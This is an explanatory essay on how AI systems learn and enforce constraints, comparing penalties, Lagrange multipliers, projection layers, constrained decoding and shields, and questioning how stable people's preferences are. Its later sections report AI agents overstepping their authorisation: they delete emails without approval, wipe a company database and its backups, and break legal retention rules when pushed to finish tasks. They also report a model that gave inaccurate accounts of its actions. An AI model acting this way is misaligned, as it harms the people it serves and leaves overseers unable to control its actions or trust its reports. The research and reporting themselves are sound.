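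The theorem therefore shows only that a person who satisfies the axioms has no absolute limits. It does not show that every constraint is really a penalty, because a reasonable person may not have to satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who writes a goal as a reward should be aware of what a reward cannot express, including values that have no common scale.

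### One penalty, three people

Suppose a system subtracts λ from a flat's utility for every thousand of rent above 1,500. D is 400 over, so it scores 0.95 − 0.4λ. The penalty needed to keep it out depends on how good the alternatives are for the person:

| Weight on space | Best affordable flat | λ needed to keep out D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, at 0.90 | above 0.125 |
| 0.7 | A, at 0.69 | above 0.65 |
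| 0.5 | A, B and C, all at 0.55 | above 1 |

With λ at 0.5, the system works for the first person and recommends D to the other two, although all three have the same limit.

Raising the penalty by setting λ above 1 works for everybody with these four flats, but it could still fail if a flat at 1,510 were added. With λ at 2, that flat would lose only 0.02 for being over budget, so it would win if its utility were more than 0.02 above that of the best affordable flat. Utilities here range from 0 to 1, so a fixed penalty above 1 for any violation rules out every unaffordable flat as long as there is an affordable one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a comparable result for controllers, the programs that steer a machine. Any large enough penalty for failure makes the best controller both safe and as good as any safe controller can be.

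In such cases a penalty can do everything a constraint does, except when no flat is affordable. A solver with a hard limit then reports that there is no answer, while a system with a penalty recommends the highest-scoring flat without warning that it is over the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to another kind of penalty, common in training neural networks, that multiplies the constrained quantity itself by a fixed coefficient. For the flats, this would penalize the whole rent and not just the excess over 1,500. They do not object to penalties on the violation alone. They argue that a fixed coefficient sets how much utility offsets each unit of rent but does not specify the limit of 1,500. Finding a coefficient that produces the right limit takes trial and error. In one of their tests, a network had to have at least half of its parameters at zero,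 and finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs.

### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrange multiplier replaces the fixed penalty with one that changes during training. After each step, the system updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − limit))

The penalty weight λ rises while the system is over the limit, at a rate set by η. Suppose the limit on excess rent, measured in thousands, is 0, λ starts at 0, and η is 1. The system recommends D, which is 0.4 over, so λ rises to 0.4. The increases stop once D no longer scores highest, which leaves λ at 0.4 for the first person in the table, 0.8 for the second and 1.2 for the third, so nobody has to choose a penalty for each person. But the system first picks D once, twice or three times, respectively, which is harmless in a calculation but not when each step is a dose for a patient.

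Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed coefficients across six orders of magnitude. Fourteen left the average at 54 per cent or below, and six raised it to 75 or more. With the same 20 numbers as values of η, the multiplier reached the target 15 times. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 74 for the fixed coefficient that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a coefficient that works, so the multiplier's advantage is that it needs fewer training runs. Each run with a multiplier took about 5 per cent longer in this test and under 2 per cent longer in the test with seven runs.

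### When the two problems have different answers

If the problem is convex, then under mild conditions the constrained optimum also solves the penalised problem when the penalty coefficient equals the final Lagrange multiplier. Convexity means, roughly, that any blend of two options is also an option and is at least as good as the average of the two. This often holds for doses, but not for flats, which cannot be blended.

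Suppose flat E is listed at a rent of exactly 1,500, with scores of 0.72 for both space and quiet. It is now the best affordable flat for the person with w = 0.7. Let c be the penalty per thousand of the whole rent.

- E costs 100 more than A and is 0.03 better, so it beats A only if c is below 0.3.
- D costs 400 more than E and is 0.23 better, so E beats D only if c is above 0.575.

The system can never recommend E because no value of c meets both conditions. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a problem whose options form a smooth curve. If the penalty applied only to the excess, the system would select E once λ passed 0.575.

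An adjustable multiplier does not automatically help. In a CMDP, it usually falls again when the cost is below the limit. If we apply that rule to the rent, with η at 1, the system soon settles into a cycle of recommending D once and then A four times. The average rent is exactly 1,500, and the average utility of 0.74 is higher than E's. This is the best possible result if the limit applies to the average, but it is useless to somebody who has to pay the rent every month, and who never sees E. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier's swings in their own example before it found the right answer.

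Some problems have no good solution without this kind of alternation. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why the right multiplier is not enough. Suppose again that the limit is a 10 per cent chance of D, and that the system incurs a penalty whenever it recommends D. If the penalty is below 0.26, the system always recommends D, and if it is above 0.26, it never does. At exactly 0.26, D and A tie, so recommending D every time scores as well as recommending it one time in ten. Even the correct multiplier therefore does not determine how often the system should choose each flat.

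*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known theorem that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value, provided that some policy is strictly within the limit. For the flats, both values are about 0.72. But as the tie shows, equal values do not guarantee equal policies. The condition also fails for a hard limit of zero, since no policy can have a cost below zero. A large multiplier may still work there, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

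*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places CMDPs in a class of goals that no unchanging reward function can express. One remedy is to let the reward change, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) does by updating the multiplier while the system is in use and letting the policy respond to its current value. The paper proves that this produces the optimal mixture of actions, much as the cycle of D and A does. Szepesvári points out that random choices are hard to defend when accountability matters. But if designers rule them out, even finding out whether any policy meets the limits can be computationally intractable.

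### When the task changes

A penalty tuned for one task may be wrong for the next. Lindner and colleagues, whose Adaptive Constraint Learning algorithm learns only the limits that matter to a decision, tested this in their driving simulator. One car had to keep the total cost of its bad driving below 1. For the other, they subtracted the same cost, multiplied by λ, from the reward. They then changed the goal or the road.

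| Scenario | Goal | Penalty reused from the first scenario | Constraint reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hold a target speed | Works once tuned | Works |
| New goal | Pull over to the right | The car fails to pull over, because the penalty is too strong | The car pulls over safely |
| New road | Hold the speed, with three vehicles in the way | The car tries to get through the vehicles | The car stops before reaching them |

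Lindner and colleagues then searched for a suitable λ in each scenario and found that each needed a different one. Even the smallest λ that kept the cost within the limit gave less reward than the constraint, which needed no tuning. They show the difference in a graph but don't report the numbers.

This is good evidence against reusing a fixed weight, but a better penalty was available for the comparison. The one tested applied to the whole cost, so it discouraged even driving well within the limit. Penalizing only the cost above 1 might have carried over better. Both cars also had the true driving rules, so the experiment tested how to use a constraint but not how to learn one.

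A penalty learned from the porter's detour round sleeping patients can fail when conditions change. The direct route takes three moves and the detour five, and each move loses one point. A penalty of 3 points for passing the patients explains the detour. Now suppose deliveries become urgent and each move loses two points. The direct route loses 9 points, including the penalty, and the detour loses 10. A robot with the penalty now goes past the patients, while one with a constraint still goes round. Liu and colleagues make the same point with two paths whose rewards change.

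Yue and colleagues analysed this trade-off for systems that learn from demonstrations. Folding the inferred rule into the reward reduces the number of samples their guarantee requires by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But in a new environment, a change in rewards or in where actions lead can cancel the penalty. A separate cost keeps the system safe in the critical places that the old and new environments share. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learned such a cost from feedback on a simple robot and used it unchanged to train a four-legged one, which did about as well as one trained with the true cost. Leaving information about the robot's own body out of the learned cost probably helped.

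Separate constraints do not always work better than a fixed penalty. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk without tilting too far. With a well-chosen fixed penalty, the robot stayed within the limits but walked at only about 0.3 metres a second. With ROGER, a method that adjusts the weights during training, it reached 0.6. However, CRPO, an established constrained method, made the robot no faster than the fixed penalty did, and another, PDO, let it tilt by about 20 degrees. A multiplier can also penalise violations too little. *ILCL* (2025), which infers rules about the order of events, attributes some violations in new settings to a Lagrangian approximation that favours high reward.

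*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme from the reward hypothesis and specifies a robot's task, reaching a final pose without falling, entirely through constraints. The robot learned the task this way, but not with a standard Lagrangian method and a hand-written reward. The paper claims only that a suitable reward is difficult to design, not that none exists. So even if a suitable reward always exists, people may find a constraint easier to write down.

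### When nothing is completely safe

Every car journey carries some risk of a collision, so a system that may never accept such a risk has to leave the car parked. A person with the same rule could not cross a road. People do cross roads, which suggests that they satisfy the continuity axiom, at least for physical danger.

In practice, engineers therefore limit the expected cost, as in a CMDP, or the probability of a violation:

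P(cost > limit) ≤ δ

The cookie manufacturer who wants at least 95 per cent of customers to like a recipe has a requirement of the second kind, with δ at 5 per cent. The two kinds of requirement can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one driving program brakes too hard on 10 per cent of trips, at a cost of 1 each time, and another has a collision on 1 per cent of trips, at a cost of 50 each time. Their expected costs per trip are 0.1 and 0.5. A limit of 0.2 on the expected cost allows the first program and forbids the second. A limit of 5 per cent on the probability of any violation forbids the first and allows the second.

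Penalties can enforce both kinds if the system tracks the cost it has accumulated. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that, above some finite penalty, every optimal policy for the penalised problem meets the limit. Such a policy may not be the best one that meets the limit, because a very large penalty makes the system too cautious. An infinite penalty in effect bans every course of action that could lead to a violation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which lets it prove upper bounds on both the lost reward and the violations.

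A rule that allows some risk can still be a constraint. If the risk limit δ is 5 per cent, no gain in speed can justify a risk of 6 per cent. A system that only penalises risk would accept 6 per cent for a large enough gain.

Some limits that people call absolute are negotiable. Someone who set a limit of 1,500 might well take a much better flat at 1,510. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a hard constraint can impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants, and they recommend penalties for such preferences. For real requirements, they argue that constraints improve accountability, because raising a limit from 1,500 to 1,510 is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a language model that should never give unsafe replies ends up giving a few in exchange for slightly more helpful ones, a trade that nobody stated.

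### An experiment that could settle it

Simulations cannot show whether people's limits are hard constraints or large penalties, because the researcher decides in advance which kind the simulated user has. A few refusals from real people would not show this either. When the person with w at 0.7 refuses D, the system learns only that λ is above 0.65. If it then set λ to 0.7, it would still recommend a perfect flat at 1,900, which would score 0.72, over A, which scores 0.69.

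A better test would ask people for their limits, then let them make real choices among options that break those limits by various amounts while getting steadily better in every other respect. Some options should carry only a small chance of a violation. A penalty describes people well if nearly everyone eventually accepts a violation and requires a similar improvement in return from one task to the next. It describes them poorly if many people refuse every offer or if the improvement they require changes with the task.

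The same answers could then train two systems, one to learn a penalty and the other a separate limit. The researchers would change the available options and the goal without retuning either system, then count how often each recommended something the person refused and measure how much utility it gave up to avoid doing so. The penalty should apply only to violations, so that the comparison tests it in its strongest form. Results should be reported separately for each kind of limit, since people may be willing to exceed a budget for a good enough option but not to accept something they are allergic to.

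## Where should a constraint be enforced?

A system that has learned a constraint still needs a way to follow it. Some researchers build the constraint into the step that produces each output, so the system cannot produce a forbidden one. Others train the model to respect the constraint and rely on what it has learned.

The case for building the constraint in is that every output is then guaranteed to satisfy it. Suppose a program plans three meals a day for someone with a nut allergy. If it has learned to avoid nuts 99.9 per cent of the time, it will still include them in about one meal a year. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that penalising violations during training does not guarantee that a network will meet its constraints in use.

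Training can cover limits that nobody can formalise. Suppose the person looking for a flat lets an AI agent (a program that can act on its own) write to landlords, and asks it not to say anything embarrassing. No solver can check an email for that, but a language model trained on many examples may be able to. Lists of rules also leave gaps. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses four categories of agent action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Five of the 18 actions in its scripted day fell outside all four and ran automatically.

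### Moving an answer into the feasible set

A solver guarantees a permitted answer by searching only the feasible set F, but a neural network computes its answer directly, without a search. Researchers can add a final layer that moves the answer to the nearest point in F, an operation called projection. *Pinet* (2025) writes it as

y = the z in F that minimises ‖z − y_raw‖²

where y_raw is the network's own answer and y is the corrected one. For a single linear constraint, a·z ≤ b, this becomes

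y = y_raw − [max(0, a·y_raw − b) / ‖a‖²] a

Suppose a budgeting program suggests spending 1,300 a month on rent and 400 on travel, but the total must not exceed 1,500. The two amounts count equally, so a is (1, 1) and ‖a‖² is 2. The suggestion is 200 over the limit, so the layer subtracts 200/2 = 100 from each amount and returns 1,200 for rent and 300 for travel. It would leave a suggestion within the limit unchanged.

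The nearest permitted answer may not be the best one. If money spent on rent is worth twice as much to this person as money spent on travel, the projection lowers their utility by 300 units, while cutting only travel would lower it by 200. *CAffNet* (2026) adds a learned term that can move the answer to a different permitted point. When that term is zero, the method reduces to ordinary projection.

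Designers can keep the layer in place during training so that the network learns to allow for it. But the layer hides some errors. A suggestion of 1,400 for rent and 500 for travel would lead to the same final answer, so training does not penalize the network for going further over the limit. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that the effect of such layers on learning is poorly understood, particularly when they change the network's output a lot.

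*Pinet* requires a convex set, so it cannot choose among separate flats. Goertzen and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear constraints. Their layer replaces each constraint with a linear approximation near the current answer, moves the answer towards meeting it, and repeats. Under certain conditions, this reduces the violation below any tolerance the designer chooses, which is slightly weaker than ruling out any violation.

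### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

Many outputs are combinations of choices. In the earlier timetable, meetings X and Y had to be in different slots. Suppose a network gives X an 80 per cent chance of being in the morning and Y a 70 per cent chance, and treats the two as independent.

| X | Y | Network's probability | With forbidden timetables removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Morning | 56% | 0% |
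| Morning | Afternoon | 24% | 63% |
| Afternoon | Morning | 14% | 37% |
| Afternoon | Afternoon | 6% | 0% |

The last column sets the forbidden timetables to zero and rescales the others. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer that does this and can also represent links between the choices. In tests that included finding paths and predicting preferences, the layer was more accurate than competing methods and never broke a constraint.

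Such a layer needs the total probability of all permitted outputs, which can be hard to compute with many variables and complicated rules. *Casper* (2026) therefore aims for a layer that guarantees its outputs satisfy the constraints, works on large problems and needs no engineering beyond a statement of the rules.

*Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) instead applies the constraint during training, by penalising the network for the probability it gives to forbidden outputs. In the table, that probability is 62 per cent. Training might cut it to 1 per cent, but a system that picked timetables at random according to the network's probabilities would still produce a clash one time in a hundred.

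### Blocking words

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. In constrained decoding, before the model chooses each token, a checker blocks any that would make it impossible to complete the text validly (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). Any text the model finishes has the required form, but *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly instead of finishing, and that smaller models do so more often.

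The guarantee covers what the text contains, but not whether it is accurate. Suppose an agent fills in a form and a checker allows only rents up to 1,500. The agent could enter 1,400 for flat D, which actually rents for 1,900, and the checker would accept it. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that its guarantees do not cover whether the output means the right thing.

Blocking tokens can also distort the choice among valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of five-digit binary strings in which a string that starts with 0 can contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model considers all strings equally likely, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent. But both digits are valid at the start, so the model chooses 0 half the time, and each time it does, it has to produce 00000.

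A model that had learned someone's preferences could in this way obey the rule but stop reflecting those preferences. To avoid this, the checker would need the probability that each token leads to a valid ending. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* calls this probability intractable to compute exactly. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that the problem is worst when the model gives little probability to valid tokens at many steps.

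### Blocking actions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that rejects or changes unsafe actions before they take effect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a shield should change an action only when necessary. If the chosen action is permitted, the system carries it out. Otherwise, it can take the best permitted alternative.

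Blocking only the final step before an accident may be too late, as with the heavy trolley and the glass door. The shield therefore has to look ahead, which requires a model of where actions lead. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives formal safety guarantees during and after learning, provided the safety-relevant parts of this model are known.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in a simulated world where the learner could slip into lava. Learners with a shield earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while those without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

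The guarantee weakens when the system has to estimate the model from experience. Suppose a robot has crossed a wet floor 20 times without slipping. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but even with a true risk of 14 per cent, the robot would get across safely 20 times in a row about one time in 20. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields based on single estimates can allow safety violations. It instead builds a shield from a model that accounts for this uncertainty.

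*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield meant to work without a complete model. Earlier shields of this kind check only one or a few steps ahead. This one learns to estimate the chance that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, it made training considerably safer without reducing performance. But the estimate can be wrong, so this shield offers less certainty than one with a complete and accurate model.

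### Training and instructions

In training, a fixed penalty or a Lagrange multiplier usually controls only an average, so the system can still break the limit in particular cases.

A user can also write the rule in the prompt. Models trained to follow instructions often follow the rule, but they can still produce a forbidden output. *Decode-Time Grammars* explains that prompting and further training only change the probabilities of tokens, while blocking a token prevents the model from producing it.

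| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs | Can it cover limits nobody can formalise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver restricted to F | Every output meets every rule it has | Formal rules and enough computing time | No |
| Projection layer | Every output is in F, or within a chosen tolerance of it | Numerical outputs and, in many methods, a convex set | No |
| Zero-probability layer | No forbidden combination appears | Logical rules and a manageable calculation | No |
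| Constrained decoding | Finished text has the required form | A checker for unfinished text | No |
| Shield | Risk stays within a set level | An accurate model of the dangers | No |
| Penalty or multiplier in training | At best, a limit on the average | A way to score violations | Yes, if people can judge examples |
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | A model that follows instructions | Yes |

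### How often language models break limits

Models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test based on constraints from real conversations, accuracy fell with length even when there was only one constraint, and it fell much more when users introduced several constraints one after another.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that compliance with prohibitions fell more than compliance with requirements as conversations grew longer. The language model Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but included a required reference number every time. Two other models showed a similar pattern, while a fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules. Failures depended more on the amount of text than on the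 number of turns, and repeating the rules early enough restored compliance. These were formatting rules, so the study does not show whether compliance with more serious prohibitions falls at the same rate.

Agents also overstep in short tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks based on real cases. In one, the user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. The researchers left the unauthorised action technically possible but made sure the agent could finish the task without it.

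Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model, settings and agent software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations than malicious instructions did (23.5 versus 17.6 per cent). Many of the limits were implied by the request, so these figures also count breaches of limits that were never stated. The test looked only for specific actions chosen in advance, so it may have missed some violations.

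Violation rates can be much higher when an agent cannot finish its task within the rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three such tasks. In one, the agent had to shrink a set of records but could reach the target only by deleting some it was legally required to keep. The agent could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, telling agents to keep going until they finished raised the violation rate from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent.

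The researchers then added simulated users. Three open-weight models broke the rules 68.8 per cent of the time with no user present. The rate was 65.3 per cent when the user replied that they trusted the agent, and 41.7 per cent when the user asked why the agent had taken its last action.

A prohibition in the prompt is weak protection because the agent can lose it. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It deleted or archived hundreds anyway. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation, and her instruction was lost. A constraint can also be lost when one agent passes work to another, which *MasDrift* (2026) calls constraint loss. A separate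 control that blocked deletion until Yue approved it would not have depended on her instruction staying in the conversation.

In the other case, a coding agent deleted the entire customer database of PocketOS, a small software company, and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent did so with a single command to the company's cloud provider. An access key without permission to delete the database would have blocked the command, whatever the agent had learned.

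### Can better training close the gap?

OpenAI has reported large improvements from training. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI calls alignment, meaning training models to act as people intend, its "primary lever", but it also monitors models in use. It acknowledges that models can recognise tests, which limits what these results show.

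Astra's good results in one test of authorised scope did not carry over to another. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in this respect. In September 2026, the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which it sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

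The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. This fits what Lee and colleagues found, although they produced persistence with prompts, and OpenAI had yet to establish what caused the change in its model. The case also shows a practical weakness of relying on training, since a new version can lose good behaviour that an earlier one had learned, while an access control stays in force when the model changes.

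The evidence therefore favours enforcing a limit outside the model when someone can write it down precisely. Training is still necessary for other limits, and it also makes the model less likely to attempt something the outside controls would have to block.

### When the constraint itself is wrong

Enforcing a learned constraint exactly also enforces any error in it. Suppose the system has learned a rent limit of 1,350 when the true limit is 1,500. It removes flats A and B and recommends C to the person with w at 0.7, who loses 0.28 in utility and never sees A. If it has learned a limit of 1,950, it recommends D every time, although the person cannot afford it.

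A soft constraint would help only when the learned limit is too low. With a penalty of 1 for every thousand over the limit, A would lose 0.05 and still beat C. When the limit is too high, D incurs no penalty, so the system recommends it whether the constraint is hard or soft.

One remedy is a safety margin. If the person's answers show only that the limit is between 1,450 and 1,600, the system can enforce 1,450. This protects the person but may exclude good options. It would rule out flat E, which costs 1,500 and is worth 0.72 to this person, and leave A, which is worth 0.69. A margin also doesn't help if the system has missed a rule entirely.

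Another remedy is to ask the person to confirm the rule. The system could show the best option that the rule excludes and ask, "I left out A because it costs more than 1,350. Is that right?" This would reveal a limit that is too strict. To catch a missing rule or a limit that is too loose, the system has to ask before it acts. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 per cent of the other runs. The researchers did not assign agents to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways.

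Confirmation protects people only if they look at what they are approving. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between pairing the agent with a user who simply trusted it and leaving it alone. They also cite figures from Anthropic, another AI developer. New users let its agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent.

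### What would settle the choice

A useful experiment would give the same agents the same long tasks under four arrangements: the rule only in the prompt, training to respect the rule, a control outside the agent, and training combined with that control. Some rules should be easy to formalise, such as a spending limit, and others should require judgement, such as not embarrassing the user. Some rules should also be slightly wrong, because learned constraints often are. Researchers would count violations, unfinished tasks, and acceptable actions that the system refused.

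The experiment would have to be large, because an agent that breaks no rules in 100 runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. Independent evaluators should choose the tasks and keep them secret so that developers cannot train for them.

Training alone would be enough if violations stayed that rare across new tasks and new versions of the model. Outside controls would be worth adding if they blocked little useful work and prevented violations that training had missed. If most of the remaining harm came from breaking rules that nobody had managed to formalise, better controls would not help much, and the effort should go into training and asking people the right questions.

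## How far can people's answers be relied on?

Every method described so far depends on what people tell the system, in words or through their behaviour. Most assume that a person has a fixed utility function and fixed limits, and reports them with occasional mistakes. Psychologists who study constructed preferences, starting with Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, argue that people often form their preferences while choosing. If so, the way a system asks can change what the person wants.

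Suppose the person looking for a flat chooses A over C, then visits a friend on a main road, and the next day chooses C over A. Both answers fit only if w is exactly 0.5, where the two flats tie. A Bayesian system with β at 10 returns to an average w of 0.5 and values all three affordable flats at 0.55, as it did before it asked anything. That is sensible if one of the answers was a slip. But if the person learned from the visit how much they mind noise, the first answer is out of date. A system that dropped the first answer would estimate w at about 0.27 and recommend C.

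### The case for each picture

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarises the classic evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that people may choose A over B yet rate B higher on a numerical scale, which no single utility function can explain. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate. Slovic concluded in 1995 that people build their preferences from whatever seems relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the order of the questions can affect the answers.

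People may not be aware of these influences. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position, and people cited differences that did not exist.

Someone who believes that people have fixed utilities can accept these findings and treat the inconsistency as noise around a real preference. If a person chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, a system can record a weak preference for A, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* agrees that this is often reasonable. In the Bradley–Terry model with β at 10, a 75 per cent choice rate corresponds to a utility gap of 0.11. In the MACHOP study, preferences that the system learned from people's answers about some Sudoku explanations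 also carried over to a new puzzle, which would be surprising if people had invented each answer on the spot.

There is also a practical argument for the assumption. If a person's utility function changes with the questions asked, there is no fixed standard to measure regret against, and the guarantees in the earlier sections become meaningless.

Both pictures may be right about different things. The amount someone can pay depends on their income and savings, however a system words the question. How much quiet is worth may depend on which flats they have just seen. The two pictures lead to different designs:

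| Design choice | If preferences are fixed | If people form them while choosing |
|---|---|---|
| First question | The most informative one | One that shows what is available |
| Order and wording | Any clear version will do | Vary them, and check whether the answers change |
| Conflicting answers | Treat one as a slip and ask again | Ask what changed, and perhaps trust the newer answer |
| When to stop | When the estimate is precise enough | When the person has seen enough to judge |

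Dragone and colleagues describe two methods, SetMargin for people whose criteria are fixed and the Critiquing Preference Perceptron for people who discover criteria during elicitation.

### Mistakes that people do not notice

Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply labelled as the one they had selected. People failed to report the swap in 91 per cent of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped-in reply called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

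The experiment shows that people can be so weakly attached to a choice that they will defend its opposite, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the choice was firm. It does not show that 91 per cent of people's answers are wrong, because nobody swaps the choices in ordinary data collection, the participants could no longer compare the two replies side by side, and some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu also cites studies in which swapped choices influenced what people chose later, which fits the idea that people construct their preferences better than the idea that they make random slips.

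The participants agreed with the existing labels for the same replies only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This figure reflects both mistakes and real differences between people, so it does not measure any one person's error rate.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a standard set of comparisons and trained reward models on them. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But for a small model, reversing 16 per cent halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies. For a larger model, the gap halved at 33 per cent. With half the labels reversed, using the small model to pick the best of 64 replies was no better than picking at random, although its scores for the chosen replies kept rising as it had more to choose from. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss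 moderate damage.

Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30 per cent. This is worrying because people are least sure of close comparisons. However, someone who is merely unsure would still get about half of them right, so reversing them all introduces more errors than ordinary uncertainty would.

Replacing people with language models introduces other errors. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen a reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, but most models abandoned a correctly reported choice when Wu explicitly pressured them.

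### Clarifying questions and missed violations

A system that asks good questions can also make people less careful with its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people and six everyday scenarios: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, visiting New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each scenario had three parts, each with one stated constraint and one preference left open. The smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but participants could decide whether to install it themselves.

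Each participant worked through three scenarios. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions, which covered the preferences in two of the three parts; for the rest, it answered straight away. Everyone received one answer that met all the constraints and two that each broke one. The answers that broke a constraint still followed any preference the participant had given. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might be offered one they could fit but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the violation by comparing the two.

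Participants then either accepted the answer as it was or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

| Measure | No questions | Questions first | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Violating answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Violating paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
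| Violation named in the request | 38% | 30% | No |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |

Asking people questions raised their acceptance of correct answers and of answers that violated a constraint by similar amounts. Both groups could still partly tell the two apart, accepting correct answers more often by 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. Some of the increase is a benefit of asking, because the answers suited people better, and requests based on personal preference fell from 19 to 11 per cent of cases. The comparison between the groups is therefore stronger evidence that people accept more answers in general after questions than that they overlook more violations.

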